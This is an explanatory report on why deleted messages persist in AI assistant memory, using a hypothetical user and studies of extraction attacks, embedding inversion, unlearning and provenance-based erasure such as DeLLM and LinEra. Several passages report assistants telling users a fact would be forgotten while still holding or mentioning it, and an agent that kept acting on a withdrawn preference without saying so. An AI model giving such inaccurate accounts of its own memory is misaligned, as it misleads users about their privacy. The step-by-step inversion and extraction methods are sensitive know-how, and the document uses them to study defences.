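The three methods together found 67 facts in ChatGPT, and its memory screen showed 33 of them. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but that general question turned up only 26. In Claude, the three methods together found 26 facts, while the screen and the separate questions each found 21.

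These figures come from only two invented people, and the products have changed since. The tests coincided with the rollout of ChatGPT's new summary and came before Claude's redesign. The researchers deleted the chats to isolate the memory, but companies can take weeks to clear deleted chats from their systems, so some of the hidden facts may have come from chats not yet removed. Even so, a user who found nothing on the screen would often have been wrong to conclude that nothing was stored. All five products also revealed some facts after the researchers deleted everything the settings allowed.

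Mara would do better to ask directly whether the assistant remembers that she was pregnant. A "no" would be weak evidence, because Copilot denied having one invented user's date of birth and then supplied it when the prompt was worded differently. The question also hurts to ask, and asking it in an ordinary chat adds another message about the pregnancy. In ChatGPT, she could avoid adding to the lasting record by asking in a temporary chat that is allowed to use existing memories, which can read them without saving new ones.

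Zaman and Hoque looked for memories in data exports. ChatGPT's exports contained the saved memories they studied, but they found no memory field when they exported their own data from Claude and Gemini. Anthropic now states that Claude's exports include all memory data, so users may find it there.

### Whether people understand and use the controls

*Ghost of the past* (2024) found that 28 of 40 users did not know the system was using memory. The management screen listed the memories without marking which were private, and no participant noticed the private information in them without prompting. Three people deleted everything because of the privacy risk, and two kept everything despite it. Neither group had a convenient way to separate the harmless entries from the private ones.

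For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young students, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some thought it lasted only as long as a conversation. Others thought their chats were added to the model's training data, and others thought, roughly correctly, that the system summarised what they said and stored the summary. Many said they did not know, including one who worked on AI research.

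People's beliefs about memory probably affect whether they use the controls. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation has no reason to look for a delete button, and someone who thinks everything goes into training may see no point in pressing it. One participant had switched memory on and "never opened the management interface". Another knew how to delete a memory in the interface but doubted that this would remove it from the company's database.

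Besides a list of memories, participants wanted deletion on a timer, a warning before the system replaced an old memory, and an explanation of which memories had shaped a reply. One wanted to be able to tell the assistant to "shut up" about a topic. ChatGPT's Sources and "Don't mention this again" features now partly meet the last two requests. The interviews predate both features and provide little evidence about older or less educated users, whom the researchers suggest studying next.

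Xu and colleagues surveyed only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so they had more reason than most to learn the controls. Some struggled to search a long list of memories or find the right conversation. Some did nothing because they did not know what would work. Others deleted the information or asked the AI to forget it, sometimes more than once, and still wondered whether it was "truly gone". Because the survey left out everyone else, it can't show how common these difficulties are.

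Some companion users also doubt that deletion removes the provider's copy. One person interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) was sure that the provider kept a copy "on their side of things". Others felt more in control, especially of how the companion saw them. Many participants shared more with companions than with general assistants such as ChatGPT, and shared more over time, so misunderstanding deletion could do them more harm.

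Unclear documentation makes all this harder. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues listed 788 settings and actions across their 30 products, using the companies' own privacy policies and help pages. The companies stated the default for only 40% of these, and for 19% of the opt-outs that users have to request from the company. The audit covered documents available in the United States and did not test whether the settings worked.

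A walkthrough study by Zhuoyang Li and others, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, followed the steps users take to view, edit, delete and restrict their data on several chatbot platforms. Xu and colleagues summarise it as finding differences between platforms and ambiguity about what a request typed into the chat changes. Mara typed such a request in June, which takes less effort than using any of the menus. OpenAI says that asking ChatGPT to forget a saved memory works, but leaves mentions in past conversations untouched. When Ohrimenko told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget, the fact remained.

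## Copies that survive when a message is deleted

Suppose Mara's app lets her delete single messages. In March she writes that she is pregnant and due in September, and in June she deletes that message. It disappears from her chat history, but its content stays in several other places.

| Where it remains | What is left | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The companion's reply | Congratulations on the pregnancy | The companion and Mara |
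| Extracted fact | "Due in September" | The companion, and Mara if the app lists facts |
| March summary and profile line | She was expecting a baby | The companion, and Mara if the app shows them |
| Vector index | The message's embedding, marked as deleted | Anyone with the index files |
| Free space in the database | The message, word for word | Anyone with the database files |
| History table | Old versions of memories | Anyone with the database files |
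| Backups | Everything the store held on the backup date | Anyone with the backups |
| Model weights, if the company trained on the chat | Possibly a trace | Possibly anyone who uses the model |

If Mara only wants the companion to stop asking about the baby, the text it can read when it replies matters most. If she fears a leak, the company's files matter too.

### Texts the system wrote from the message

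Most delete buttons act only on the item the user can see. *Always-On Agents* found that these buttons do not delete the summaries and embeddings made from that item. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds to this list the lessons an agent has drawn from experience, stores that several agents share, and audit records.

Copies also spread through conversation. Ohrimenko gave a small model only the last five messages of a chat at a time. When the model wrote the eighth message, those five no longer included the user's remark about living in Paris, but they did include the model's fourth message, which had drawn on that remark. The eighth message therefore also revealed the location.

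How much detail gets copied depends on the model that writes the memory. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a model with 1.5 billion weights write summaries and extract facts from them. It copied 14 of the secrets exactly into these derived memories. A related model with 7 billion weights copied 60 of 71. A more capable model may therefore leave more behind when a user deletes the original message.

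### Asking an agent for a deleted secret

An assistant that names a deleted fact might be reading a leftover copy or guessing. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used a control to distinguish the two. For each of 200 invented people, the researchers set up two versions of the same agent. They stored a message containing a secret code in one version's memory, let the software build a summary from the stored messages, and then deleted the original message. The other version went through the same steps with a harmless message instead.

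The researchers then asked each agent one direct question about the code. Agents whose memory had once held the code gave it exactly in 68% of cases. In a second group of 200 people, built from different templates, the figure was 64%. The control agents never gave the code in either group.

The summary in this test was the stored messages joined word for word, so the agent only had to read out a surviving copy. In a second experiment, the whole code appeared nowhere in memory. Each code had three parts, a region, a word and a number, which were kept in separate records along with a public rule for joining them. Three models still reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no agent produced the full code, but the agents gave away the region and the word for most people. An app that removed "September" from Mara's record but left "expecting a baby"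 would have the same problem. *MemCut* (2026) examines how facts can also be pieced together from messages that never stated them.

The three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, are small, date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models in current products. The experiment also used artificial codes and a memory system built for the study, so the percentages don't predict how often ChatGPT or Claude would reveal something a user had deleted.

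The fault lies in the memory store. The models' weights never contained the secret and never changed. When the memory held only the original messages and no summary, deleting the message reduced recovery to zero. Deleting the summary, or rebuilding it without the message, also reduced recovery to zero. A stronger model would receive the same leftover text and would probably read it more reliably.

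Xie and colleagues tested whether stronger models would withhold a fact when the user had explicitly asked for it to be forgotten. They used newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and counted a request as honoured only if the fact stayed hidden under several kinds of questioning and unrelated memories survived. No system honoured more than 1.5% of requests. Some systems could not delete anything, and the simplest one stored the request as another message, as Mara's app did in June.

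A test can also miss a disclosure. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring software recorded no recoveries for Mistral and Phi-3 when the prompt asked for the answer in a format the software wasn't set up for. About three quarters of the replies to the first group's questions contained the secret anyway. Anyone who checks a deletion should therefore read the replies as well as the score.

### Five ways to delete

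Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to delete information in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They took 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a public benchmark for long-term memory, and planted three random tokens like "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in each. An agent couldn't guess these tokens, so if it produced one, it must have got it from memory.

Before any deletion, attacks on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, extracted the tokens 73% of the time on average when the memory kept the user's messages in full. When it kept only key facts, the rate fell to 29% because summarising had already dropped many of the tokens. The agent's ability to answer questions about the user also fell, by about five percentage points.

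The researchers then compared five deletion modes on only 50 histories. The first mode deletes nothing and serves as a control. The last two columns show how often an attacker could still extract a token from Gemma.

| Mode | What happens to the message | What happens to the summary | Full messages in memory | Key facts in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Nothing | Nothing | 79% | 21% |
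| Message only | Token removed, embedding left as it was | Nothing | 0% | 21% |
| Message, then new summary | Token removed, new embedding | Rewritten from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| Full purge | Token removed, new embedding | Token removed, new embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Tombstone | Token replaced by "[REDACTED]", new embedding | The same | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the message worked when memory held nothing else. Once the system had written key facts, the token was as easy to extract as if nobody had deleted anything. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same result, at 22%. All three modes that also changed the summary reduced the extraction rate to zero.

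The 21% is low because the summaries had already lost most of the tokens, and a summary is much more likely to keep a pregnancy than a meaningless string, so the figure should not reassure Mara. The zeros are also easier to reach with tokens than with ordinary facts, because software can find every copy of a unique string by searching for it, but a search for "September" won't find "Mara is expecting a baby". To rewrite the right summaries, the app needs a record of which messages each summary came from. The study also counted only exact copies, so it would have treated a deletion as successful even if a paraphrase survived.

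### How a deleted fact grows back

Even if Mara deletes both the message and the extracted fact, the March summary remains. When she mentions in July that she is tired, a search may return that summary, and the companion may use it to write a new fact, "Mara is tired because she is expecting a baby". This is *regrowth*, in which the system recreates a deleted fact from the data that remains. The new fact is dated July, so it looks more current than the one she deleted, and it doesn't refer to the March message.

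Saleh and colleagues tested whether regrowth, in which an agent saves a recovered secret to memory again, makes later disclosure more likely. After agents had recovered a deleted secret, the researchers let some of them save it again, then asked for it in a new session. With Qwen, all 76 agents that could save the secret disclosed it again, compared with 64 of the 76 that could not. For Mistral and Phi-3, saving made little or no consistent difference. Most of the later disclosures would therefore have happened without regrowth, because the old summary was still there.

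One defence is to filter new memories. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stores a scrambled fingerprint of each deleted value and blocks any new memory that matches. It stopped every attempt to write the secret back, but the agents went on revealing it at the same rate, because the filter checks only new memories and the summary containing the secret was already stored. To remove that summary, the system has to delete the message's closure, meaning the message and everything derived from it.

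This filter also compares exact text, so if it blocked "due in September", it would still let "baby coming in early autumn" through. A filter that compared meanings would catch more, but it might also block news of a later pregnancy.

### What stays in the files

The companion can't read everything that survives. Some of it sits in files that only the company, a contractor or a thief would open.

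Deleting a row from a database usually just marks its space as free. SQLite, a database built into many apps, leaves the old text in that space until new data overwrites it. After Ameur and colleagues deleted their 35 planted secrets in the ordinary way, they found all 35 by searching the raw files.

Some systems make an extra copy of a memory when they delete it. The memory layer mem0 keeps a history of every memory in a separate database, and its delete operation saves the old text there. Ameur and colleagues gave mem0 six messages, two of which contained secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for the two topics and deleted the three memories that matched. A user looking through the remaining memories would have found no secrets, but all three secret details were still on the disk.

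Embeddings, which databases store as vectors, can also stay behind after a message is deleted. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, which links each vector to its nearest neighbours so that a search can move from one to the next towards the best match. Removing a vector could break the paths that run through it, and repairing them takes time, so the software marks the vector as deleted and leaves it out of the results, but searches still pass through it.

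Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three such systems and then deleted 500 of them. ChromaDB reported that the records were gone, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors, practically unchanged, from its index file. The type of index they tested in FAISS has no delete function. They couldn't read the vectors in Weaviate's files directly, but the files grew after the deletion. The researchers tested open-source software on their own machine, and companies may clean up their indexes on a schedule.

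A backup keeps everything that was in the store when the company made the copy. Rebuilding an index removes deleted messages from the current files but not from last week's backup. The time older backups take to expire may be part of the reason companies allow up to 30 days for deletion.

### Rebuilding a text from its embedding

A leftover vector matters partly because it can be turned back into words. An embedding has plenty of room to encode a short message. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers, which take up about 6,000 bytes in a common format, while a 70-character sentence takes up about 70 bytes. Some companies have still treated embeddings, which look like meaningless lists of numbers, as safer to store than text.

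The numbers depend on the exact wording, so two different sentences almost never get the same list. Recovering a text therefore becomes a search problem. Given an embedding *e* and the embedding model *φ*, the attacker looks for the text

*x̂* = argmax cos(*φ*(*x*), *e*),

the one whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction as *e*. Nobody can try every possible sentence, but Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, found a way to get close by repeated correction:

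1. A language model, trained on millions of texts paired with their embeddings, makes a first guess from the list of numbers.
2. The software computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the target.
3. A second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
4. The software repeats the last two steps until the match stops improving.

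The first guess was almost never exactly right. With 50 rounds of correction and several candidates kept at each round, the method exactly recovered 92% of short passages about 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For an older OpenAI embedding model, the rate of exact recovery fell from 61% for texts of up to 32 tokens to 8% for texts of up to 128.

Messages to a companion are often short, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on prompts of 60 to 80 characters, using current commercial models and at most five rounds of correction. With text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces, compared with 24.5% of general instructions. Many health prompts follow familiar patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to rebuild.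 Training the method's two models for text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

The method recovers less from unfamiliar kinds of text. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from deleted vectors of biographies of living people. They recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes until they retrained the method on clinical language.

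An attacker needs the vector, and usually either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked pairs and only sends queries to the embedding model. Someone who already suspects the answer needs less. Ameur and colleagues compared the vectors they recovered after deletion with those of 100 candidate sentences for each secret, and the true sentence was the closest match in 26 of 35 cases. A person who wondered whether Mara had been pregnant could test a sentence saying so against others in the same way.

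All of this can happen without the companion malfunctioning. An isolated vector wouldn't make it mention the baby, but ghost vectors matter for Mara if the files leak.

### If the company trained on the chat

Everything so far concerns data stored outside the model. If the company also trained a model on Mara's chat, some of the chat's content may be in the weights. The model is unlikely to repeat word for word a sentence she mentioned once, but neither she nor the company can easily rule that out.

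Deleting a chat keeps it out of a model's training data only if training hasn't started. When Anthropic began asking users for permission to train on their chats, MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that deleted conversations would stay out of future training and that the company would keep consenting users' data for five years. According to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, withdrawing permission later does not remove earlier chats from training runs already under way. For example, if a user agreed in March and a run began in May, deleting the chat in June would be too late to keep it out of that model's training.

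Removing something from a model's weights, which researchers call *machine unlearning*, differs from deleting it from a data store because training spreads the effect of each text over billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model learned. Every user shares those numbers, so a change made for Mara changes the model for everyone.

The most certain way to remove a message from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a large model. A company can cut the cost by dividing the training data into separate parts in advance, so that it only has to repeat the training on the part that contained the message. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model. One of them, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text to make the model less likely to produce it, but this can damage the model's other knowledge. Researchers tried in 2025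 to make gradient ascent more stable, and benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE now test how well such methods work.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, point out that these methods were designed for models without a memory. In an agent, a fact deleted from either the weights or the store can return through the other. The model may reproduce a fact deleted from the store and save it again, or it may read a leftover summary containing a fact that unlearning had removed from its weights. They call this *backflow*, which is a form of regrowth with one more source.

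The method cleans the store first, so that the model doesn't read the fact while being trained to unlearn it. It then trains the model to respond to the unwanted material as uncertainly as an untrained model would, and continues ordinary training on material it should keep. On medical question sets, this improved the privacy measure by 24.8% and kept accuracy above 90%. The improvement doesn't guarantee removal, and exam questions are very different from the personal news someone might share with an assistant.

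Many apps could not use unlearning. Xie and colleagues note that it does not apply when the model is frozen, and an app that rents a model from another company usually can't change its weights. Companies that can change the weights are cautious about what they promise. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* tells users that they may ask for deletion, but that their rights are limited and that acting on requests about its training data is complex.

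## Tracing and erasing everything made from a message

To delete a message and everything derived from it, a system needs a record of what it derived. In September 2026, Ohrimenko proposed a way to keep such a record, after showing that deleted facts could reappear in three large products.

As in her ChatGPT test, asking Copilot to forget a sensitive fact did not work, even though she also removed it from the saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not keep the fact but mentioned it later in the same chat, because it was still in the chat history.

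The Gemini test was stricter, since Gemini lets users delete single prompts. Ohrimenko told it "I live in Paris" and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. She then deleted the part of the chat that mentioned Paris by name, but Gemini's answers about the Seine and the Louvre remained. When she asked for a job application paragraph that included her preferred city, Gemini wrote that it was Paris. She was not in France at the time, so her location can't explain the answer.

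### Which texts depend on a message

Ohrimenko's definition starts from the model's context. When a model writes a reply, context(*m*) is the set of messages the software gave it to read. A message *taints* a reply if it was in that reply's context. It also taints the reply if it was in the context of some earlier reply that was itself in the context, and so on back through any number of steps. The *dependence set* of a message *m* is the message plus everything it taints:

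Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every *m*′ whose context included *m*.

This is the closure of the message. The rule counts a reply as tainted even if the model ignored the message while writing it. Ohrimenko accepts this strictness because the message could have influenced any reply whose context included it.

If Mara's app recorded what the model read each time it wrote something, we could use that record to work out the dependence set of her March message.

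| Text the app wrote | What the model had read |
|---|---|
| Congratulations, March | March message |
| "Due in September" | March message |
| March summary | March message, congratulations |
| Condolences, May | Message about the loss, March summary |
| Profile line, May | Message about the loss, March summary |
| Draft email about leave | Leave request, profile line |
| Draft email about the cot | Refund request, profile line |
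| Assurance, June | Request to forget, profile line |

The March message leads to the summary, which leads to the profile line, which leads to both emails and the June assurance. The dependence set contains eight texts. Together with the message, they make up nine of the thirteen texts in the store, along with their nine embeddings. The other four texts are Mara's other messages.

To remove the pregnancy from the app's memory, she would also have to select the message about the loss and her request to forget. Everything the app made from those two messages is already in the set, so adding them brings the total to eleven. Her requests about the leave and the cot would remain.

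The set also contains things she may want to keep. The refund email is in it only because the app showed the model her profile line, though the model hardly needed that line to ask a shop for a refund.

### DeLLM

How much a deletion removes therefore depends on what the model reads. Most assistants show the model the latest exchange for each reply. Under Ohrimenko's definition, each reply then taints the next, so deleting a message would require deleting everything the assistant wrote after it. A running summary that the model reads every time has the same effect.

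Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, sits between the user and the model and limits what the model reads:

1. When a message arrives, DeLLM searches the stored messages and picks at most five whose embeddings are similar enough to it, with a cosine above 0.25.
2. It sends only those and the new message to the model, in a fresh session.
3. It saves the exchange and adds it to a *provenance graph*, with a link from every message the model read to the reply it wrote.
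4. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the links forward from them and deletes everything it reaches. It does not store the request, as Mara's app did in June.

She tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano. In one test, 100 invented people each shared ten facts and later asked the assistant to remove one. Another language model judged whether the answers were right. With an ordinary memory, the models still answered questions about the removed fact correctly in 96% and 98.5% of cases. With DeLLM, both scored 2.5%, close to the 1% and 1.7% they scored by guessing with no memory. The models using DeLLM still answered every question about the facts people had kept.

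A second test used 440 facts about fictitious authors, 40 of which the user asked to remove. These questions are easier to guess, and a model without memory got about a third of them right. DeLLM ended up near that level. With an ordinary memory, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on the facts the user asked to remove rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests to forget had repeated the facts and moved them closer to the questions.

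Reading less made the models slightly less accurate on 100 long conversations between people. They answered 79% and 69% of questions correctly with DeLLM, and 84% and 76% with the full history. On the fictitious authors, they did better with DeLLM than with the full history, probably because they had less irrelevant text to search through.

The provenance graph also did better than searching for similar text, which Ohrimenko tested by deleting every message whose embedding was close to the request. On 20 of the invented people, a loose threshold left 9% of the facts it was meant to remove answerable and cut accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required an even looser threshold, which cut accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%. Xie and colleagues found that some existing memory systems also could not limit a deletion to what the user had asked for.

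These tests were easier than Mara's case because the requests identified the exact message to remove and each person stated the fact only once. DeLLM also counts a message as deleted if the model can no longer read it, so the text may stay on the disk, where a thief could find it.

### Erasing with keys

A provenance graph lists what to delete, but the company still has to find every copy of each item, including those in free space and old backups. LinEra, a system Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids this search. It encrypts every stored item and links the keys, so destroying the key to one message makes that message and everything derived from it unreadable.

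To do this, LinEra has to track what each derived memory came from. It uses what Ameur and colleagues call the *sound rule*, which treats everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory as that memory's parents. This includes the new messages, the recent ones shown alongside them and every memory that retrieval returned. The software only has to log the prompt, so applying the rule doesn't require knowledge of how the model works.

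The rule confines a message's influence to its closure because a model's output depends on its context, its weights and chance. If neither the deleted message nor anything derived from it was in the context, the new text can't contain anything from that message. Applying this to each memory in the order the system wrote them shows that no memory outside the closure contains anything from the message. The argument assumes that the weights never learned the message's contents and that no other source message repeats them.

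LinEra gives every item a random tag *t* and computes its key from a secret *S* that the company holds. For a source message, the key is

*k* = *F*(*S*, *t*),

where *F* produces a random-looking number for each tag. The key of a derived memory also depends on the keys of its parents:

*k* = HKDF(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *F*(*S*, *t*)).

HKDF is a standard function that combines its inputs into a new key, and nobody can compute that key without all of them. Computing the key to Mara's March summary therefore requires the key to her March message. Computing the key to her profile line requires the summary's key, and so also the message's key, even though the profile line has no direct link to the message.

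When Mara deletes the March message, LinEra changes *S* so that it can no longer produce that message's key. This change, called a *puncture*, works because *S* is the top of a tree of secret numbers, or seeds. Each seed produces the two seeds below it through a one-way calculation, so anyone with a seed can work out every seed below it but none above it. The seeds at the bottom are the values of *F*.

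A small tree with three levels below the top has eight tags, from 000 to 111. To puncture tag 101, LinEra discards the top seed and keeps three others: the seed for all tags starting with 0, the seed for those starting with 11, and the seed for 100. Those three still produce the values for the other seven tags, but nothing can produce the value for 101. The real tree has 32 levels, so a deletion adds at most 32 seeds, or about a kilobyte. From time to time, LinEra can re-encrypt everything still readable under a fresh secret and start again with one seed, which took a minute for a million items.

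After the puncture, no copy of the summary, the profile line or the emails can be read. Last month's backup still contains them in encrypted form, but the key to decrypt them no longer exists. This works only if the backup doesn't also contain an old copy of *S*. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping *S*, which is small, in a separate hardware module designed to hold keys.

Embeddings need the same protection because they can reveal text. LinEra encrypts them in groups, with a key that depends on the keys of all the items in the group. When a user deletes one of the items, LinEra decrypts the group just before the puncture, drops the affected embeddings and encrypts the rest with a new key. After that, old copies of the group are unreadable.

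Each derived memory also has its own tag, so Mara could delete the outdated "Due in September" and keep the message it came from.

### Testing the keys against an attacker

Ameur and colleagues tested LinEra on the ten LoCoMo conversations, which contained 71 planted secrets. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote summaries and facts from the conversations. The researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and the current keys. The attacker searched the readable records and raw bytes for the exact secrets, compared embeddings with candidate sentences, and checked whether any readable memory derived from a deleted message still mentioned its topic.

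| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Separate key for each item | 67 |
| One key for each group of sessions | 67 |
| LinEra, with parents chosen by similarity | 13 |
| LinEra, with the sound rule | 0 |

When each item is encrypted with its own key, destroying a deleted message's key makes the message unreadable in free space and backups. But the summaries and facts made from the message have their own keys, which the researchers did not destroy, and all 67 recoveries came from these copies.

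The 13 came from a method of recording parents that took less compute. For each derived memory, the software recorded as parents only the three items in the context whose embeddings were closest to its own. When the model folded a secret into a summary about something else, this method could miss the message the secret came from. The topic of the secret leaked.

The zero is expected, because Ameur and colleagues also prove that an attacker who obtains everything that remains after the deletion learns nothing about the deleted item or its closure, except that the item existed and how many other items came from it. The test shows that the software does what the proof requires. The proof assumes that the standard cryptographic functions are secure, and it doesn't cover the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion.

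### How much else disappears

The sound rule erases every memory that the model wrote with the deleted message in its input, even if the memory made no use of that message. How much is lost depends mainly on how many conversation turns fed into each memory, directly or through older summaries. Ameur and colleagues call this number the *fan-in*, *f*.

Suppose users delete a random share *p* of their turns. A memory survives only if none of its *f* turns is among them. Each turn escapes deletion with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is about

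(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If *p* is 1%, a fan-in of 4 means that 3.9% of memories are lost (1 − 0.99⁴), and a fan-in of 100 means that 63% are lost (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Ameur and colleagues compared this formula with two ways of writing memories. In the first, the model summarised a whole session at a time and read the three most similar older memories. Its average fan-in was 181.5 turns, and deleting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of its memories. In the second, the model extracted facts from four turns at a time and read no older memories. Its average fan-in was 3.8, and the same deletions erased 3.8% of its memories.

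Putting the average of 181.5 turns into the formula gives a loss of 84%. This is too high because many memories come from far fewer turns and are more likely to survive. Applying the formula to each memory separately and then averaging gives 77.2%, much closer to the measured 73.0%. For the four-turn method, the same calculation gives 3.8%, which matches the measured loss.

Deleting a single turn can also erase many memories. In an earlier run with a smaller model, five conversations averaged about 190 derived memories each, and deleting one turn erased 58 on average. Deleting one of the oldest messages, such as Mara's from March, probably erases the most, because later summaries have had more time to build on it.

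The formula also assumes that people delete messages at random. Someone who wants to forget a pregnancy will delete messages that are close together and about the same thing, and many of these will have contributed to the same memories. The total loss would then be smaller than the formula predicts.

### Shorter excerpts and rewriting

Ameur and colleagues found two ways to reduce the damage. One is to write memories from short excerpts, as the four-turn method does. The other is *re-derivation*, in which the same model rewrites the lost memories after a deletion, using the surviving messages and memories. The new memories have only surviving parents, so the guarantee still holds.

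The effect was measured by asking the 7-billion-weight model 1,323 questions that it should still have been able to answer from its memory after the deletion. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| | Whole sessions | Four turns at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| 1% of turns deleted | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| 1% deleted, then rewritten | 27.9 | 31.8 |
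| 10% of turns deleted | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| 10% deleted, then rewritten | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Rewriting restored the score in every case. After the 1% deletion, the model had to rewrite either 169 whole sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor, or only 57 short excerpts. Short excerpts also led to better answers when nobody had deleted anything, possibly because the model left out fewer details.

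Still, short excerpts don't suit every kind of memory. A model that never reads older memories can't detect when a new message makes one of them false. It would store Mara's news in May as a new fact and leave "Due in September" unchanged. A profile is meant to draw on months of conversation, so its fan-in is large, and an app that followed the sound rule would have to rewrite it after almost every deletion. With short excerpts, the model also copied more secrets word for word, 68 of the 71 compared with 60 for whole sessions, so an app that uses them has more need to delete derived memories properly.

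Existing software would need changes as well. Ameur and colleagues connected LinEra to mem0, which shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. In a run of 60 messages, carrying out the deletions erased all but 3 of the 130 memories. With mem0's usual settings, an app would have to rewrite nearly all of its memories or lose them.

Rewriting a summary also depends on which messages are left. If Mara mentioned being tired at work only in the message she deleted, the new March summary can't include it. If the model rewrites the May summaries from her requests about the leave and the cot, it might infer the pregnancy again.

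### Withdrawing first, repairing later

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also follows the links from a deleted item, but concentrates on what the assistant can use during the repair. The method first blocks access to everything those links reach. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material, tests each new version and makes it available again only if it passes and everything it depends on has been repaired. Because rebuilding everything takes a lot of resources, the software calculates which repairs are worthwhile.

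In tests on records of AI agents using tools and carrying out long tasks, six existing memory systems, including mem0, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent after a deletion, correction or change of software. MemoRepair left none. After deletions in the tool records, it restored 22.4% of the items that were candidates for repair, at about 60% of the cost of attempting every repair, which restored 24.6%. In the long tasks it restored only 5.1%, because most of the items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

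MemoRepair addresses Mara's main worry, since the companion could not mention the baby while the app was rewriting its summaries. It doesn't protect her files, because withdrawing an item from use doesn't erase it from the disk.

### Rerunning the conversation

A message also leaves traces outside memory stores. During a long session, an assistant keeps a working state made up of the conversation so far, summaries of its earlier parts, plans, and the model's saved calculations about text it has already read. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that deleting a saved memory during a session did not change what the agent revealed in that session. Telling the agent to forget didn't work either. When the researchers asked "what were you told to forget?", it gave the information in at least 87% of cases.

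Their method restores the session to the point just before the information arrived and reruns everything from there without it. If a session has *T* steps and the information came in at step *τ*, this takes *T* − *τ* + 1 steps. For a secret that arrives at step 150 of 200, the system reruns 51 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always take fewer. On average, their method recomputed about a ninth as much text as restarting the whole session.

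The researchers also checked whether the agent kept acting on information it no longer mentioned. Users ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrew the preference. An agent that had never been told the preference chose the other provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the original statement but left the agent's own notes in place, it still chose the other provider 80% of the time and never gave the reason. After a rerun, the rate fell back to 32%. Mara's companion could similarly keep acting on the pregnancy without mentioning it.

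A rerun can't undo an email the agent has already sent. It also has to use the user's later messages as they are, although the user might have written something different if the earlier exchange had not happened. This matters a great deal for a companion. Mara's message about the loss makes sense only as a reply to what came before, and rerunning the spring without the March message would leave the companion without the context to understand it.

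### Deletion receipts

Some systems give the user a record of each deletion. ForgetAgent, described by Ameur and colleagues, deletes an item from each layer of an agent's memory and issues a deletion receipt.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) explains how such a receipt can work. The software keeps several stores made from the same memories, such as a search index and a graph. When a user asks for erasure, it records which stores have to remove their copy, checks each removal separately and produces a receipt. It also writes the event to a log where each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so the fingerprints no longer match if someone alters an old entry.

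Mara could tell from the log whether someone had tampered with the record, but the receipt covers only the listed stores. A copy in a backup, or in a tool that nobody registered, would not appear on the receipt.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten mechanisms in their own software that they had built and connected correctly but that either did nothing or gave no reliable sign of working. None produced an error message. The researchers concluded that a mechanism's own signals can't show that it has failed. A receipt written by the software that did the deleting has this weakness unless something else checks the stores.

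### What tracing misses

Deleting a closure removes one message and everything made from it. If Mara also sent a message in April mentioning her due date, that message has its own closure, which the app has to find by searching. Facts can also survive without being repeated. *MemCut* starts with systems that have already deleted the disclosure and all its descendants, yet some facts can still be recovered from other messages.

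A system can't erase copies that have left it. LinEra can make the draft email about Mara's leave unreadable in the app, but her employer still has the email she sent. The same goes for a chat she shared through a link or information the companion passed to another app.

An incomplete record of parents is a more serious weakness because it may go unnoticed. When Zhao and colleagues removed a random 1% of the links from their provenance graph, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available to the agent. With 5% removed, 61.8% did. The effect is large because a missing link can hide an entire branch. If Mara's app failed to record that the March summary came from her March message, it would also miss the profile line, the emails and the assurance.

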